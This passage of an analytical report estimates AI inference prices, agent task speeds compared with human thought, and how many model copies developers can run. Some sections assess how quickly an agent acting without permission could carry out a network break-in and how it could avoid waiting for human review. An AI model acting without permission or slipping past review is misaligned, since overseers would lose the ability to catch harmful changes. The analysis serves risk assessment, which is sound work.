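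To separate the two effects, the group looked only at open models, which any company can download and host. Competition should keep the price of hosting them close to its cost. The group took the lowest price from any provider for each model. They first sorted the models into bands by their score on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, and tracked the record-low price in each band. Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 28 per year, with an average of about 12. They then ran one regression on all open models with middling scores to estimate the effect of release date on price, adjusting for score. By this method, output prices and a blend of input and output prices fell by a factor of only 3 to 4 per year. Their overall estimate is a factor of 3 to 10 per year.

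Several choices make this figure lower than Epoch AI's. Leaving out proprietary models removes most of the effect of the price war. The regression includes ordinary models as well as record-breaking ones, and a series made up only of records falls faster. The group also used providers' 2025 prices for models of all ages. Because the providers ran old and new models on the same current chips, the figure largely excludes hardware improvements.

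Better hardware accounts for only a small part of the fall in price. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Adding that back to the MIT estimate gives a technical improvement of roughly 4 to 15 times a year. In November 2025 the same researchers estimated that the price of a given benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which is within that range.

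The method depends on the lowest price for an open model being close to its running cost. When a reader questioned this, the group agreed that many providers probably set prices for a service tuned for quick responses, which costs more than the cheapest possible one. Results on other benchmarks were similar but noisier. Even so, the lower estimate is the better guide to how many copies a developer can run on its own hardware, because the developer pays running costs, not list prices. Epoch AI's estimate describes what customers saw in two unusually competitive years.

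The price of the best model has not fallen in the same way. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, $50 for Claude Fable 5.1 in September and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, costs $40, down from $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

### The price of a finished task

The cost of a job depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price per token. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of assignments with several steps, at less than a third of the cost. The price per token had fallen by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens or from reusing stored input, for which OpenAI had cut its charge by 60%.

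A task can cost more even when the price per token falls. If a new model costs half as much per token but writes three times as much reasoning, each task costs 50% more. Gundlach and colleagues found output prices falling only about half as fast as input prices, which matters here because a model that reasons at length produces mostly output.

Task prices can also exaggerate a trend when the dates are close together. OpenAI reports that the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost, two and a half months after Astra's release. If that rate continued for a year, the same work would become more than 10,000 times cheaper, which is not a reasonable expectation. The test, which OpenAI designed, compares an expensive flagship with a model built for economy, and a company can switch from one to the other only once.

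### What a fast copy costs

OpenAI charges different prices for the same model depending on how soon the customer needs the answer. GPT-6 Astra's standard price is $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists half that price for batch jobs, which can wait, and double for fast mode. IT之家 lists Ultrafast at $300, six times the standard price.

If the standard service generates 50 tokens per second, a million-token reasoning chain takes about five and a half hours and costs $50, ignoring input charges. If Ultrafast generates 300 tokens per second, the same chain takes 56 minutes and costs $300. Almost anyone who needed the result that urgently could pay the extra $250, so price hardly limits the speed of a single copy.

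Price limits how many fast copies a customer can run. A standard copy that writes continuously costs $9 an hour, while an Ultrafast copy costs $324, because it writes six times as many tokens and each token costs six times as much. For $1,000 an hour, a customer could run 111 standard copies or three Ultrafast ones, and the standard copies would together write about six times as much. Ten thousand copies would cost $90,000 an hour at standard speed and over $3 million an hour at Ultrafast speed.

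The premium for a moderate speed-up has dropped. When Anthropic launched fast mode, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported a price of $150 per million output tokens on Claude Opus 4.6, six times the standard rate, for 2.5 times the speed. By June, Anthropic was charging $50 on Opus 4.8, twice the standard rate, while still charging $150 on Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 might be more efficient, or Anthropic might have wanted to attract customers; the prices alone aren't enough to tell. In November, Anthropic was again charging double the standard rate for fast mode on Claude Fable 5.2.

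### Where speed and price might go

Published price forecasts are conditional and undated. Epoch AI expects that any capability available today will soon be very cheap if the trends of 2023 to 2025 continue. Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious, observing in 2025 that the steepest price falls were already slowing towards the rate for open models. Unless algorithms start to improve faster, they expect limits on investment and hardware to keep an AI workforce from expanding overwhelmingly fast.

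The disagreement makes a large practical difference. The table below applies each rate to the $324 hourly price of an Ultrafast copy of GPT-6 Astra. It assumes that fast services fall in price at the same rate as ordinary ones, which nobody has established.

| Yearly fall in price | Basis | Cost per hour after one year | Time until 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 times | Better chips alone | $217 | 11.5 years |
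| 3 times | Low end of the MIT estimate | $108 | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | High end of the MIT estimate | $32 | 2 years |
| 50 times | Epoch AI's median | $6.50 | 1.2 years |

Forecasts of speed are vaguer and come mostly from companies selling fast AI systems. Er expects Cerebras's design to keep its advantage as models grow, because a larger model can be spread over more wafers. An OpenAI manager told Journal du Net that the company was scaling up many new techniques it had not yet made public. Neither gave a figure for future speed. The fastest frontier service on sale would need to be 13 times faster to reach 10,000 tokens per second, the point at which Davies and colleagues expect that faster memory alone will no longer be enough.

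## How fast people think, and how to compare it with tokens

The usual way to compare a model's speed with a person's is to convert a human rate from words per minute to tokens per second, then divide the model's rate by it. GPT-5.6 Sol produces about 54 tokens per second on its standard service and up to 750 on its fastest. Depending on which human rate is used, the standard service comes out anywhere from somewhat slower than a person to 20 times faster.

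### Words per minute

Speech is the easiest rate to measure. *What will GPT-2030 look like*, a 2023 essay forecasting the abilities of future models, puts it at 160 words per minute, within a normal range of 120 to 200. In *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, Kamper (2026) trained his models on 960 hours of English audiobooks containing 9.4 million words, or about 163 per minute. People may well think faster than they speak, because speaking requires them to move their tongues and jaws. Listeners can follow faster speech, since *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites several studies in which comprehension stayed high at up to 275 words per minute.

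Typing is slower. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a speed of 120 words per minute for an advanced typist. The typist is copying a manuscript, so the figure excludes time spent deciding what to write.

*How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies of silent reading with more than 18,000 participants. Adults averaged 238 words per minute on English non-fiction and 260 on fiction, which has shorter words. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words per minute, and Education Progress gives a maximum of about 800 under favourable laboratory conditions. The paper's average for reading aloud was 183.

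Reading speed is a poor match for a model's output speed, because readers don't have to compose the sentences they read. Reading corresponds to prefill, the stage where a model processes the whole prompt in parallel. A person needs about 25 minutes to read a 6,000-word document, which is about 8,000 tokens. Even a model that took a full second to process it would be 1,500 times faster.

Inner speech, the experience of thinking in words, is the closest of these to thought. In *The Rate of Inner Speech*, Korba (1990) had people solve verbal problems silently while he recorded electrical activity from the muscles they use to speak. They then reported the words that had gone through their heads, mostly fragments, and expanded these into a full account of how they had solved the problem. The GPT-2030 essay gives the rates as 380 words per minute for the fragments and about 4,200 for the full accounts.

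The figure of 4,200 words a minute is the length the explanation would have, divided by the time the person spent on the problem. Nobody in the experiment was producing words that fast. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, asked 20 adults to make up complete sentences both silently and aloud, and the silent ones were only slightly faster. The participants timed themselves, so the exact difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that inner speech reaches 380 words per minute only by leaving most of the words out.

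Korba's figures also rely on people remembering their own thoughts accurately, and a rate in words per minute has no obvious meaning for someone who doesn't think in words. Nedergaard and Lupyan report that inner speech varies among adults from nearly constant to nonexistent. In their studies, people with little inner speech did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but switched between tasks just as well as others.

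The GPT-2030 essay uses 380 words per minute as the human thinking speed because most of the rates it collected fall between 300 and 400. It put reading at 300, but Brysbaert's average is lower, which makes that cluster look less convincing. The 380 figure is best treated as a convention. Epoch AI also uses it, and calculates that a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day.

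### The naive ratio

The standard conversion is four tokens to three words, so 380 words per minute is about 507 tokens per minute, or 8.4 per second. The table converts the other rates the same way and divides each of GPT-5.6 Sol's two speeds by each rate.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Ratio at 54 tokens per second | Ratio at 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
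| Typing (advanced, copying) | 120 | 2.7 | 20 | 280 |
| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 | 15 | 210 |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.1 | 13 | 180 |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | 10 | 140 |
| Inner speech, as fragments | 380 | 8.4 | 6 | 90 |
| Inner speech, expanded afterwards | 4,200 | 93 | 0.6 | 8 |

The last two rows describe the same thoughts. The standard service is six times faster than a person if a model's written reasoning is more like the fragments, and slower if it is more like the full explanation. A model's reasoning is usually fairly explicit, which favors the full explanation in the bottom row. But it can also be repetitive, and then much of the text adds little.

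Converting words to tokens also adds some error. The GPT-2030 essay uses four tokens for every three words, but its author suspects that three for every two, or even two for every one, is more realistic. At two tokens per word, a person thinking at 380 words per minute processes 12.7 tokens per second, and the ratios of 6 and 90 drop to about 4 and 60.

The essay also points out that a model is writing as well as thinking. Some of what it writes, such as code or an argument with references, would take a person far longer to produce than inner speech of the same length. But models are wordy, so each word accomplishes less. These two effects bias the ratio in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

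In the essay's April 2023 measurement, GPT-4 produced 493 tokens per minute, almost exactly the 500 it assumed for a person. This match doesn't mean that machines that think like people must think at about the same pace. Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that no law of nature makes human thought a speed limit, and the speeds commercially available since then support him.

### Ten bits per second

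Zheng and Meister avoid words and measure people in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits therefore pick out one possibility from about 1,000, and Meister told The Transmitter that this is roughly how many different strings of letters a typist could produce in the next second. For the typist at 120 words per minute, the calculation is

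$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}}\times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}}\times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}}=10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. The measure counts only differences that change the result. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains, hitting a key slightly harder adds no information, because the text stays the same.

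The typist's fingers might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister looked for feats in which people take in information without having to act on it immediately. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits, so he absorbed 11.8 bits per second. The 2018 record-holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards took in about 226 bits in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. Another champion memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. These are some of the best performers in the world, so most people would presumably be slower.

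Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told the *New York Times* that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He expects that counting them would give a vastly higher rate (Zimmer, 2024). But he accepts the argument for conscious tasks, calling it "pretty airtight". His criticism matters little for the comparison with a language model, because that comparison is about deliberate thought.

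A more relevant difficulty is that the paper's own table includes higher rates: 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an article by Angle for a company that makes brain implants, summarises the same findings as "less than 50 bits per second". The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The speech figure measures the sequence of sounds, while *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives an estimate of about 13 bits per second at the level of words.

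The result also depends on how well the researcher can predict the next word, because a predictable word carries less information. Kamper estimated that speech carries about 31 bits per second using a simple statistical model, 28 using a small neural one, and about 25 using a much larger language model that worked from the written text. At the pace of his audiobooks, 25 bits per second is about 9 bits per word, whereas Zheng and Meister count only 5 for their typist. With Kamper's figure, the typist's rate would be nearly 19 bits per second instead of 10. This is an upper estimate, since a better model might predict more of the text.

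A factor of two would matter a great deal in calculating a speed ratio, but it hardly matters to Zheng and Meister, who are trying to explain why people's senses take in about 100 million times more information than their behaviour uses. They remark that even a tenfold discrepancy would be nothing dramatic.

Converting characters to bits does not change the ratio between the model's speed and the typist's, because the calculation gives every character the same number of bits whether a person or a model writes it. A model writing ordinary English at 54 tokens per second produces about 200 characters, and so about 200 bits, each second. That is 20 times the typist's rate, the same ratio as in the typing row of the table.

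Bits are also a poor measure of deliberation. If a board argues for three hours and then takes one evenly balanced yes-or-no vote, its decision contains one bit, a rate of about 0.0001 bits per second, even though the members may have been thinking hard the whole time. Zheng and Meister's figure describes how quickly people can choose actions in tasks that require one action after another, which is why so much of the evidence comes from typists, gamers and memory champions.

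Their observation that people seem able to pursue only one train of thought at a time does carry over to the comparison with models. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A person's rate on a single train of thought is therefore their total rate, whereas a model's output speed is the speed of one copy, and very many copies may be running at once.

### Tokens per task

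For software work, at least, a model needs more tokens than a person to do the same job, whereas all these ratios assume that both need the same number. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has a set of software tasks with known human completion times, such as a debugging task that typically takes a programmer an hour. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on hour-long tasks of this kind. A person thinking at 380 words per minute would get through about 30,000 tokens in an hour, so the model used roughly 3 to 33 times as many.

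If $v$ is the model's output speed, $T$ the time a person needs and $n$ the number of tokens the model needs, the corrected ratio is

$$S=\frac{vT}{n}$$

The human thinking rate does not appear in this formula. Once somebody has timed the person and counted the model's tokens, it makes no difference whether people think at 160, 380 or 4,200 words per minute. For an hour-long task, the formula gives:

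| Output speed | Time to write 100,000 tokens | Ratio | Time to write 1 million tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 tokens per second | 31 minutes | 1.9 | 5.1 hours | 0.2 |
| 750 tokens per second | 2.2 minutes | 27 | 22 minutes | 2.7 |

The correction reduces the naive ratio of 90 to somewhere between 3 and 27. At standard speed, the model might take anywhere from half as long as the person to five times as long. A course of events that involves 1,000 hours of work would take one Ultrafast copy about 11 hours at the naive ratio. At the corrected ratio, it would take between 37 hours and 15 days, if token use grows in proportion to the work. A board that meets weekly would probably not meet during the 11 hours, but might well meet twice during the 15 days.

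Epoch AI doesn't specify whether the token counts include input, the text that the model reads. Agents read a lot, and far faster than they write. But Epoch AI calculates the cost of a task by multiplying the counts by the price of output tokens, $10 per million, which suggests that they cover only output. If half of the million tokens were input, the writing would take 11 minutes at Ultrafast speed instead of 22, and the ratio would double to about 5.

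The token counts also come from GPT-5, a 2025 model, while the speeds are for a 2026 model. Newer models may use fewer tokens. A reduction of about 43%, as GitLab measured between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, would raise the range from 3–27 to about 5–47. A model could just as easily use more tokens than GPT-5 if its developer had trained it to reason for longer.

Finally, the formula counts only writing time. It ignores the minutes an agent spends waiting for other programs, and it ignores failed attempts. If a model succeeds on half its attempts and can tell when it has failed, it needs two attempts on average, and the ratio halves.

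### Whether there is a speed of thought

Erdil's objection that "thinking speed" is not one quantity also applies to the corrected ratio, because the number of tokens a model needs depends on the task and the quality required. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, the opposite of what happens with software. Suppose a translator takes an hour over a difficult page of 300 words. A model that wrote only the translation would need about 400 tokens, which takes 7 seconds at standard speed. The ratio would be nearly 490, though the same service might be slower than a person at debugging.

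The best reply is to accept the objection and compare speeds only on harder tasks that people and models can both do, as one of Erdil's commenters proposed. If someone times a person and a model until each result meets the same standard, the ratio $S$ is well defined for that task. The decision-cycle claim doesn't require a more general ratio, because a particular failure consists of particular tasks.

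The ratio can be calculated only for tasks that both people and models can do to the required standard, so a collection of such ratios will over-represent the kinds of work that suit models. It is also hard to hold both to the same standard. For example, two repairs to a program may pass the same tests although one is much harder to maintain.

Ratios for different tasks also can't simply be averaged. If a job has ten hours of work content, and a model is 490 times faster than a person for nine hours' worth and 2.7 times faster for the remaining hour's worth, the model takes 66 seconds for the first part and 22 minutes for the second. That makes it about 26 times faster overall. The average of the two ratios, weighted by hours, is about 440, which is far too high because almost all of the model's time goes to the part at which it is slowest.

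## How long AI agents take to finish whole tasks

For a board or regulator, the most useful measure of an agent's speed is the wall-clock time from receiving an instruction to producing a working result. This includes waiting and failed attempts, which output speed leaves out. Burnell and colleagues want developers to measure response speed across the whole range of cognitive tasks, but few evaluators publish such measurements. METR times people on its tasks but doesn't report how long agents take, because that time varies greatly with the company hosting the model and the software connecting it to its tools.

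### What METR's time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, as the time people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. People often mistake the horizon for the model's run time, but it would be the same whether the model took five minutes or five hours.

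To calculate an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays professionals to do most of its test tasks as quickly as they can and averages their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

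METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a rough idea of run times. On tasks they complete successfully, agents are typically several times faster than people. If "several" means five, an agent would finish a task that takes a person two hours in 24 minutes. The main reason is that agents take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go, where a person would build it up gradually, and they look up less. Many also write code much faster.

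This comparison leaves out every task the agent failed. It also makes the agents look somewhat faster relative to people, because the people METR timed were new to each task and probably took longer than someone who already knew the project. For a break-in, though, newcomers are a reasonable baseline, since a human intruder usually wouldn't know the network either.

METR defines a long task as one that people could not easily divide among themselves. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system counts as a long task because each fix reveals a new problem. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) also warns against drawing strong conclusions from horizons of months or years, because its tasks are self-contained and most human work that takes months requires collaboration.

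### Amdahl's law

Faster text generation shortens only the part of a task that the agent spends writing. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict the effect of speeding up one part of a process, gives the overall gain:

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original time spent generating text and $s$ is the factor by which generation gets faster. Suppose an agent spends six hours of a ten-hour task generating text and four hours running tests and waiting for other programs, so $p=0.6$. If generation becomes 14 times faster ($s=14$), it takes 26 minutes, but the other work still takes four hours, so the whole task is 2.3 times faster. Even if generation took no time, the other four hours would remain, so the task could be at most 2.5 times faster.

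| Share of time spent writing ($p$) | Writing 2.5 times faster | Writing 14 times faster | Writing takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.885 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 0.98 | 2.4 | 11 | 50 |

The third row matches the 5.6-fold gain that Cerebras measured on GDP-Val. Er reports that Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol on both the standard and the Ultrafast service, with the same reasoning setting and agent software. The comparison therefore isolates the speed of the service, although Cerebras, which ran it, also supplies the chips.

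Er also reports a speedup of nearly seven times on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Sol on Ultrafast needed 11 hours 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 needed 78 hours 27 minutes. These are different models running in different agent software, and one may have written more than the other. The result is useful to a customer choosing between the two products, but it doesn't show how much Ultrafast speeds up a given model.

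In Amdahl's law, the rest of the work takes a fixed amount of time, but a faster agent can sometimes reduce the waiting too. OpenAI describes researchers who used to start experiments in the evening and review them the next morning, and it expects them to get through several rounds in one working day with Ultrafast. If a job finishes by lunchtime, they can review it that day instead of the next morning, so they save the overnight wait as well as the running time.

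### Long tasks that agents have finished

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, provides the clearest published run time for a long task. It requires a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model has never seen. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

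Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so the model was roughly 6 to 49 times faster. In calendar time, it was 24 to 204 times faster, because a person takes evenings and weekends off. Converting work content into a duration requires the lower range, because work content counts only hours worked.

The range is wide because nobody timed a person rebuilding gotree, so the human time is a guess. The model may also have seen gotree's code in training. Epoch AI thinks memorization does not explain most of its results, because models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild others they apparently had.

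Gotree is also one of the best results. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with a solve rate of 56%, and that no model solved any of the largest tasks. The 19-day run in the title was on one of them, so it evidently ended without a full solution. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), runs on many other coding benchmarks last minutes or at most hours, which is one reason so few run times are available for long tasks.

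METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In its summary of the evidence behind the report, METR (2026) cites MirrorCode to show that current agents can complete tasks that would take people weeks. Like the time horizon, this estimate describes how hard the tasks are for people and doesn't tell us how long the agents ran.

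### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger job from ordinary software development. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He created Bun, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 copies of the model working at once. In each workflow, some copies wrote code and others looked for faults in it.

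Sumner's hourly log shows that the agents added about 758,000 lines in nine hours on 4 May, compared with just over a million in the final change. "Absolutely none of it worked yet," he writes. The agents then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, places where the Rust code was not yet valid. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts that stage at about 12 hours, followed by about two days of tests on the development machine and three on the project's test servers. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, but the new version did not pass on all six platforms until 14 May.

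Judging by the token count, the copies seem to have spent much of their time waiting. They produced 690 million output tokens, or about 730 per second over the 11 days. If 64 copies ran throughout, each averaged 11 tokens per second, about a sixth of Fable 5's standard speed of around 68. With $p$ at one sixth, instant text generation would have made the project only 1.2 times faster. If 30 copies ran on average, $p$ would be just over a third. Sumner blames some of the waiting on a server setting he forgot to change, which let one slow search freeze the disk for minutes.

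Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours in total. The agents took 264 hours of wall-clock time, so together they worked about 23 times as fast as one engineer. There were 64 copies, so each averaged about a third of an engineer's pace. The port therefore shows how fast a group of agents can work, but its serial speed ratio remains unknown. The one-year figure is also a guess by Sumner, who works for the company that makes the model.

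Conditions were unusually good because the agents were translating a working program, and Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks that could run on the new version. Gergely thinks a similar project would need an equally strong test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and correcting them when they went wrong. Even so, users later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all of which have since been fixed.

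### What happens inside organisations

The gains are much smaller when agents work within a company's normal procedures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

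The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. That increase includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company over that period. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using it with how colleagues' output changed over the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use reached by April 2026. Most of the gain came from accumulated use, with only a small jump when a developer first adopted the tools.

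Even that estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI, and productive developers may use it more because they have more to do. When the researchers treated adoption as a single step, estimates of its average effect ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. They consider the company close to a best case, because it had many new repositories (separate collections of code) and no limits on AI spending. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant.

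The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month.

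By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents with those from people and found that the agents' were merged faster on average, possibly because they were smaller and more focused. This is compatible with the result from He and colleagues, who adjusted for size. Reviewers may approve an agent's small changes quickly, but this doesn't mean that they can keep up with thousands more of them.

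In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, and measured commits, the sets of changes that developers save. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents as well. But MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. App stores received more new apps, but total usage did not rise.

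Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that each is of limited use without more of the other. In the standard formula with this elasticity, output $Y$ depends on AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$ as follows, if the two start at 1 and have equal weight:

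$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling $A$ while $H$ stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but any weights would limit the gain, much as Amdahl's law limits the speedup of a single task.

Epoch AI used three AI models to estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, core contributors produced an estimated 24 hours' worth of work or more on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. On about three quarters of days, they produced less than 12 hours' worth. Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

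### Agents that wait for no reviewer

These company-wide gains are a poor guide to how fast an agent acting without permission would be, because much of the delay comes from people checking the work. If an agent takes an hour to write a change and then waits 23 hours for a review, making it 14 times faster cuts the total from 24 hours to a little over 23. The same agent would finish in one hour if it skipped the review.

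MirrorCode is closer to this situation, because nobody intervenes during a run. If its range of 6 to 49 held for other work, one agent would take between 20 hours and a week to finish a course of events with a work content of 1,000 hours. That assumption is generous, since gotree succeeded and had far less work content than 1,000 hours. An agent that nobody stops can also work for weeks and fail, as the 19-day run suggests.

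Without review, an agent still has to find out whether something works. MirrorCode and Bun both supplied tests that let the agents check this quickly and reliably. An intruder gets similar feedback from trying a stolen password, which either opens an account or doesn't. Feedback is slower if the intruder's plan depends on an employee answering an email.

An agent can sometimes avoid waiting for human reviewers without evading them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 32% of pull requests had no human review by the end of the study period, and the company had begun to approve some automatically. A harmful change that no person reviewed could reach customers as soon as it passed the automated checks.

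## How many copies can run at once

A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips have room for. No developer publishes a full count, so researchers estimate how much work a developer's chips do in a day and divide by the amount that would match one person's working output on tasks the AI can do. The result is a number of human-equivalents.

### Three ways to count

In October 2025 Epoch AI made such an estimate for OpenAI. It put the company's chips at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, with about 44% running models and the rest used for training and experiments. After allowing for the fact that chips rarely work at full capacity, it estimated that OpenAI had about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations a day for running models. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could produce very roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion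 tokens a day.

An estimate based on usage was similar. Epoch AI extrapolated from June to estimate that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for other companies' software, that comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

The harder step is choosing what to divide by.

| What stands for one person | Amount | Result for OpenAI |
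|---|---|---|
| The computing power of a human brain | 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second | About 100,000 |
| The tokens a person thinks in a working day | 240,000 | About 80 million |
| The tokens GPT-5 uses to do a working day's tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |

Dividing by the brain's computing power gives a low count because it assigns each worker an enormous amount of text. With 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, GPT-5 could write 1,700 to 10,000 tokens per second, while a person thinking at 380 words per minute gets through about eight. The method would be right if an AI needed as much arithmetic as a brain to do the same work, but language models already do a good deal of work with far less. It also counts brains that run day and night, whereas the other two methods count people who work eight hours. Converted to eight-hour days, 100,000 becomes about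 350,000. (Epoch AI calls the brain-based figure about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.)

Dividing by human thinking tokens has the opposite fault, because it treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought, although GPT-5 used about 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a human on METR's hour-long software tasks. The bottom row of the table corrects for this by using those same tasks. It is the best of the three for the decision-cycle claim, because breaking into a computer network is more like debugging a program than answering a chat message.

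Epoch AI combined the two token-based methods and reached a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The range in the bottom row has a midpoint of about 7.6 million on a logarithmic scale, so the thinking-token method seems to have widened the interval more than it moved the median. Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative and cautions that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because there was much that GPT-5 couldn't do at any price.

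A failure continues overnight, so the relevant measure for a given duration is work per hour. Seven million people working eight-hour days do 56 million hours of work a day, the same amount as 2.3 million people working around the clock.

The number of human-equivalents also differs from the number of copies. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million per second, which would mean 4.4 million copies running at once if each wrote 50 tokens per second. Each copy might do more or less than one person's work, depending on the task.

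### What the world's chips could run

Epoch AI revisited the question in May 2026 with a much more detailed model of the hardware. It estimated how many tokens per second all of NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 chips, the main products of its Blackwell generation, could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, enough for 48,000 racks, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate includes the corrections for real-world efficiency described earlier and assumes that each user must get at least 35 tokens per second.

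The number of copies that can run at once depends heavily on how much text the model has to process. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 25,000 tokens of input, the total falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it falls to 500 million.

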